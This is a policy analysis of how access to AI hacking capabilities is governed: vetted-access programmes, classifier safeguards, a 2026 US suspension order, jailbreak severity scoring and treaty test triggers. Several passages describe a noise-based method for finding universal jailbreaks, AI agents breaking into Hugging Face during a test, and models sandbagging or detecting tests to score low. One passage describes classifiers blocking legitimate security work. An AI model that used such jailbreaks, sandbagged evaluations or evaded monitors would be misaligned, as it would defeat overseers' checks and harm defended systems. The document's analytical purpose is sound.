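| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses only |
| Main uses | Secure programming, code review | Malware analysis, incident response, testing fixes | Authorised break-in tests, vulnerability research |
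| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

OpenAI's customers can use the Astra models for programming, but almost nobody outside a Red-approved organisation can use them with fewer refusals for hacking tasks.

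Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they have in mind. Individuals must be adults, and OpenAI checks their identity and whether they protect their account with a hardware security key, a small device they need to log in. After approval, an administrator must turn on access for particular people or projects. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

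Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. Organisations with API or enterprise accounts can apply for any tier, while people on ordinary subscriptions can apply only for the Defense Access tier.

Anthropic also stores all traffic to its strongest class of models for 30 days, because an attacker can split an attack into many requests that each look harmless, as GTG-1002's operators did. The company says it doesn't train models on this data and keeps a record of every employee who looks at it.

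A company can end a user's access by banning the account or retiring the model, as OpenAI will do with GPT-5.5-Cyber in February 2027. A government can also order the company to cut users off.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began its largest experiment with vetted access on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Carlini and colleagues write that the aim is to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models become broadly available.

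Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Without credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. IAPS said this was about five times the price of Opus 4.6 and doubted that independent researchers would pay that much to help projects that offer little or no reward for reporting bugs.

IAPS also noticed that the programme seemed to leave out companies like Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose equipment runs power grids and factories. Anthropic later widened the programme, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June additions included power, water and healthcare organisations. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

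Money has become less of an obstacle since then. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, prices for vetted users of that newer model start at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

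### Fable 5 and its weaker stand-in

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners, while everyone got access to Claude Fable 5, which runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic reports that this affects fewer than 5% of sessions.

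For hacking requests, the effect is a little like a cap at the level of Opus 4.8, which wrote only two complete exploits on ExploitBench. But programmers can still use the stronger model for nearly everything else, which a compute cap wouldn't allow.

This works only as long as users can't get round the classifiers. A prompt that gets round them is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. In a contest with rewards, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and didn't find one. Another tester tried 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single requests.

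Anthropic gained extra safety partly by blocking many requests that are probably harmless. A classifier that stops only clear attacks will miss some borderline ones, so the company also blocks requests that fall well within legitimate security work. As a result, programmers are refused some of the help they need with that work.

### The American order of June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after the release, ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models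 stayed available.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the administration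 described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner" and that the severity was still in dispute two weeks later.

The government relented in stages. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 stayed offline. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government worried less about known users having a dangerous model than about everyone having one with more safeguards.

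Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after almost three weeks.

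Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance security-related abilities, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos until the order, after which the Commerce Department approved users without having published any criteria. On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI said it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, as the administration had requested. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and transparent procedures.

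The order initially made no exception for allied countries. When access to Mythos 5 resumed, American organisations got it first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign Glasswing partners. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier AI with access to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. Most countries can't afford to do the same with frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a reserve. The reserve could also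 become outdated if China stopped its companies from releasing the next generation.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the June jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the last. An assessor adds up scores for four things:

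- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example if no quick repair is possible.

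Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, the June jailbreak would also have scored CJS-0. That result favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale. But it is sensible to compare a jailbreak with what other models can do, and the comparison would at least have given the two sides something specific to test.

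An experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows why somebody has to read what a jailbroken model produces. They had a team of small AI agents attack Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o 225 times each. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but a person who read the answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% of the attacks as successful and the person counted 46%. The judge's false alarms matter more than the exact percentages, because only one person read the answers and both models are old.

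CNAS would have the government do the assessment instead of the developer. CAISI and the NSA would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and match the response to the danger. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch, while a severe one could justify identity checks or a shutdown. This would be more independent than a company's own scoring, although the NSA reportedly uses Mythos for offensive work and so has its own interest in who gets access.

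### How much time vetted access buys

Vetted access gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can download a comparable model. Open-weight models have recently followed the best closed ones after about four to seven months. If a sector takes *p* months to install fixes, its margin in months is

margin = lag − *p*

A positive margin means the fixes are in place before attackers get the model. The table uses Verizon's median of 43 days, or 1.4 months, for a fairly fast organisation. The slower cases are a plant that updates every three months and one that can stop its equipment only once a year. The last column assumes that finding the flaws and writing the fixes takes two months.

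| Organisation | *p* | Margin if fixes are ready at once | Margin if fixes take two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company | 1.4 | 2.6 to 5.6 | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| Plant with quarterly updates | 3 | 1 to 4 | −1 to 2 |
| Plant with yearly updates | 12 | −8 to −5 | −10 to −7 |

The typical company gets a useful head start, but the plant with yearly updates is exposed for at least five months. The plant with quarterly updates might or might not install its fixes in time, and plants like it are common. In the survey that IAPS cites, most critical infrastructure sectors installed fixes quarterly or less often.

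Even two months may be optimistic for open-source software, since maintainers are fixing flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reports them. Organisations that get access later also have a shorter head start. A water company that joined Glasswing on 2 June started eight weeks after Microsoft, although it still benefited from any flaws that Microsoft fixed in Windows.

Two things could improve these margins. A security company can sometimes use a firewall rule to block an attack at the edge of a network long before a plant can install the fix. The lag also seems to be longer for the hardest work. IAPS estimated in April that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. Eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nobody has shown that an open-weight model can reliably write difficult exploits, although Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in July.

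Each new generation of closed models can give vetted defenders another head start if its developer again withholds the hacking abilities from other users. A plant that patches its systems once a year would fall behind each time.

### Theft, misuse and power over defenders

Vetted access leaves the risk of model theft in place. Classifiers and identity checks run on the developer's servers, so anyone who copied the model's parameters could run it without them, and stronger models are more valuable to steal. Supporters of vetted access can reply that a few companies can guard a few files much more closely than governments can watch all the world's chips. But one successful theft by a foreign intelligence service could end the head start immediately.

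Criminals can also steal or borrow a vetted user's access. VKTR, a technology news site, carried a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch.

Companies can make stolen access much less useful. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. A rule like that would have stopped the hacker in the OALABS files, who ran a web developer's copied Claude installation on another server. Hardware keys make a stolen password almost useless. Neither measure stops a dishonest employee, or an intruder who controls a computer inside the approved company. In those cases, the AI developer has to notice from the stored records that the work has changed, for example from testing the company's own network to attacking somebody else's.

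Jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards, are getting easier to find. CNAS describes a method that AISI developed in February. If a model refuses every harmful prompt, an attacker can't tell which attempts came close. AISI's researchers therefore garbled the prompts with random noise until the model answered some of them, then adjusted the attack text so that it answered more. They gradually removed the noise until the model answered the clean prompts.

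AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that AISI also jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended this to longer tasks within days. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said AISI had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, but it wants to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they succeed. This is more realistic against a criminal than against a patient state agency.

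Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm that fails the vetting has to compete with rivals that passed, and a hospital has to rely on whichever suppliers were chosen. Open applications and free credits reduce this problem, but the companies still judge the applications. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such large security projects. That could make decisions fairer, though after June the body would also need some protection from sudden government orders.

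### Vetted access and a compute cap compared

| | Vetted access | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Most criminals and amateurs from using the strongest closed models to hack | Developers from training models above a certain size, whoever would use them |
| What it misses | Stolen and open-weight models, approved spy agencies, accidents inside AI companies | Existing models, better methods, small or hidden training runs |
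| Cost | Blocked requests, vetting, stored data, and defenders left out | Perhaps $21–100 billion a year in lost programming value under a freeze, plus losses in other fields |
| Speed | A company can start on the day it announces a model | Probably years of negotiation and preparation |
| Enforceability | Each company controls its own servers, but can't control its rivals | Inspectors must find nearly all large groups of chips |
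| Dependence on foreign states | Needs nobody's consent, but foreign open-weight models limit how long it works | Needs at least the United States and China to agree |

Against ordinary criminals, vetted access is clearly faster and more precise than a compute cap. Anthropic could withhold exploit writing from the public within weeks of seeing what Mythos Preview could do, and most of Fable 5's users hardly notice the restriction. A cap that achieved the same would also have denied those users a good programming model.

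A cap protects better than vetted access against accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which vetting customers would not have prevented. It also protects better against state hackers, provided that governments don't exempt themselves. Vetted access tends to help government agencies in the developer's home country, since that government can obtain the model or influence who else gets it.

A cap could also shorten the time that vetted defenders have with a model that attackers lack, because it would slow the leading companies first while those behind them could keep increasing their training compute until they reached the limit. However, the attackers' models would also be weaker than they would have been without the cap.

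Whether vetted access works also depends on what other developers release. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, American vetting would no longer keep that ability from anyone with enough chips to run it. Moonshot's decision to leave cyber data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that at least one Chinese company sees a reason to hold back, but Moonshot made that choice voluntarily and could reverse it with its next model.

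## Using hacking tests as a trigger inside a wider agreement

An agreement between states could take account of AI hacking ability without using it to set a compute cap. It could impose duties triggered by the results of a hacking test, or make developers wait while defenders prepare. It could also limit AI development for some other reason and slow the growth of hacking ability as a side effect.

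Material for all three comes from the 2026 debate about "pacing" AI, although hardly anyone in it set out to prevent hacking. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July were mainly worried that AI would soon automate AI research and outrun human control. They wanted governments to prepare the tools for a slowdown but didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out. Security was also one of their reasons for wanting the option to buy time. Dawn Song of Meta added that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

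### A test that triggers duties

Under a trigger, states agree on a hacking test and on what a developer must do when a model passes it. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could run the test. If a model completed "The Last Ones", for example, its developer might have to report the model to the other states and guard its parameters more closely. If the model also completed "Zero Energy", the developer might have to limit access to vetted users.

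The US government has already done something like this informally. Nolan reports that it made OpenAI initially restrict GPT-5.6 because officials thought the model's abilities resembled those that prompted the earlier order against Anthropic. With so few published rules, OpenAI had little way of knowing in advance which abilities would lead to restrictions.

Companies' own policies are clearer, but each company decides whether its own models have crossed its thresholds. Some outside experts thought the Hugging Face intrusion might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. As of July, OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether the intrusion had crossed it. OpenAI later called GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, which suggests it never gave that rating to the research model behind the intrusion.

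Anterola and colleagues would base their minimum thresholds for all developers on expected harm. For each type of attack, the yearly harm is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage per success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The harm is $500 million. If a publicly available model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 10%, the harm is $1.5 billion, so the model has added $1 billion.

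The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for public API access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. With invented factors of 0.1 for vetted access and 3 for open weights, the model in the example would add $100 million or $3 billion in harm, respectively. The same test result could therefore justify allowing one kind of release and forbidding the other. The researchers say their own success rates and release factors are illustrative assumptions, so a treaty would need better data.

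A hacking test can trigger restrictions only once there is a model to test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have been too late. Developers would have to test models at intervals during training, in properly isolated environments, and secure internal models as well as released ones. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and cut off researchers' access. A treaty could require some of these precautions as soon as a model passes the test.

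### A fixed delay for defenders

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possible need to pace AI so that there is "enough time for society to harden". A timed delay would make this a rule. When a model passed the test, the testing body would start a countdown and the developer would give defenders access to the model. The developer couldn't release the model publicly, or perhaps train a stronger one, until the countdown ended.

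Anthropic gave selected defenders a similar head start, the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But Anthropic chose the interval on its own, and no other developer had to match it.

If finding and fixing flaws again takes two months, the delay would need to last about 3.4 months for a typical company, 5 months for a plant with quarterly updates and 14 months for one with yearly updates. Vetted access in one country can't guarantee the longer delays, because open-weight models catch up within about four to seven months. An agreement could guarantee them if it made Chinese and American developers of open-weight models wait too.

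Delaying only the release of models would keep public models a fixed time behind the developers' newest ones. With a five-month delay and time horizons that double every 3.6 months, public models would have about 38% of the newest models' time horizon. The delay would do nothing to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, because developers would keep building stronger models.

If training the next model also had to wait, the delays could add up to as much as 20 months after four generations. That would slow the growth of hacking ability much more, but it would also harm programmers much more. Developers could also use each wait to improve their methods and data, and so make a larger jump in ability afterwards.

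Some of the delays proposed in 2026 would not help defenders. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies wait about nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar wait for models that advance the frontier, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Both rules are meant to slow how quickly AI improves itself, but neither would stop a company from selling a new model immediately, so attackers could start using it right away too.

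### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because these limits have a different purpose, any reduction in hacking would be a by-product.

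Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, its penalty is −ln p. The penalty is 0.11 if p was 0.9, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 2.3 if p was 0.1. Pretraining loss is the average penalty over N tokens of text that the model hasn't seen before:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

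Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone predicting a coin toss.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki, the chief scientist, writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. One milestone for crossing a limit might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out.

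A limit in that range could soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76, the level of one recent model, to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate. But OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the acceleration is probably real, but notes that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error.

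A clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute cap is that better pretraining methods don't weaken it. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a fixed compute cap becomes much weaker, but a loss limit still applies.

### Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data but argued against relying on loss alone, mainly because loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI produced models like o1 and o3 by applying a lot of this training to an existing pretrained model. Kaplan compared the models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

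| Model | Pretraining loss | General ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

The same thing can happen with hacking. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and therefore have the same pretraining loss, yet GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits, so no limit on pretraining loss could allow one and forbid the other.

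Loss can be misleading even within pretraining. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.01 on one. The second gives it 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on two. The first model gets nine right and the second gets eight, but the first has an average loss of 0.92 and the second 0.59, because a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss.

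Companies' figures aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, each with a total penalty of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. OpenAI staff replied that it isn't hard to adjust for this. For example, everyone could use the same text and divide the total penalty by the number of characters.

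Kaplan's other two objections are harder to answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could change its training to make the measured loss look worse while the model stays just as good, at almost no cost. He also expects a loss limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. This could also make models better at hacking, because reinforcement learning may be what makes them reliable enough to complete a long attack.

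### What other pacing measures would show about hacking

Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's general ability after all training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

Lifland and colleagues' options for the United States range from a temporary pause to a limit on risk. A pause would stop AI hacking capabilities from advancing, along with all other AI capabilities. Under the limit, independent assessors might have to find that a company creates less than a 1% existential risk per month. Hacking capabilities would count only if they added to that risk, so a company whose model helped ransomware gangs might still pass.

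Their option of reserving most of a company's computing power for customers would also set aside perhaps 25% for safety work, most of which the company would have to publish. Larsen and Dean describe how auditors could check such a split. Companies would log every job on their chips, report the split perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they say don't advance capabilities. If 1% of the computing power in that category actually went to advancing capabilities, each sample would have a 26% chance of including such a project. Over half a year, the chance would rise to 98%, provided the auditors recognised the project.

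This would slow the growth of hacking ability, but it could also make existing models easier to get. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power used for advancing capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers, some of whom would be attackers, rises from 19% to 51%.

| Measure | What it would show about hacking |
|---|---|
| Hacking test | Ability at the kinds of attack in the test |
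| Pretraining loss | A rough minimum, with nothing from later training |
| General ability score | Roughly what to expect from a model of that strength |
| Evasion of safety monitors | Perhaps some skill at staying hidden |
| Split of computing power | Nothing directly, though the logs might reveal training on hacking tasks |
| AI's share of AI research | Almost nothing |

If states care about hacking for its own sake, they therefore need a hacking test even in an agreement with another main purpose.

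### Problems with tests in a treaty

Because a model's score depends on its tools and token budget, a treaty could require a fixed set-up for the main test and also let inspectors use any tools they like to seek a higher score. Inspectors would need enough access to do this well. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that testers with shallow access may miss dangerous abilities that users later discover, and noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn off its safety filters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk assessors.

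Tests also stop being useful quickly, as "Zero Energy" did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives another example, using tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. By September, GPT-6 Astra had probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, but the tasks were so easy for it that the researchers could say only that the figure was between 8 minutes and an hour.

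This is less of a problem for a single trigger than for a measurement, because a trigger only has to show that a model has passed a set point. But if every new model passes, the test no longer helps states decide which models need stricter treatment. The treaty could define the ability in words and let a technical body replace the tests without renegotiation. It could also treat a new model as having passed if no sufficiently hard test is ready, which would give developers a reason to help pay for better tests.

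Lifland and colleagues recommend including some private tests because secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But China would hardly accept a restriction on a Chinese model because it had passed a secret American test. The two countries could each write half of the tasks. They could also exchange a cryptographic fingerprint of each task before testing and reveal the task once they retire it, which would prove that nobody had changed it after seeing the results. Even then, they might refuse to include their best tasks, since a realistic hacking test can reveal methods that work on real networks.

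The most serious problem is that developers would want their models to score low. A developer could train a model to refuse the test tasks or do badly on them, then restore the skill afterwards. The model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and Pachocki expects models to get better at this. Inspectors could respond by testing models without safeguards and by training them a little further to see whether a hidden skill returns. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their compute reports through a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures, and test results could be published the same way.

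Inspectors could also compare a model's hacking score with its general ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that first estimate a model's general ability and then predict its score on a particular test. A hacking score far below the prediction would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove cheating. Opus 5, for example, was worse at writing exploits than its programming ability suggested, and Anthropic had openly avoided training it on cyber tasks. Such a result should lead to a closer inspection rather than an automatic penalty.
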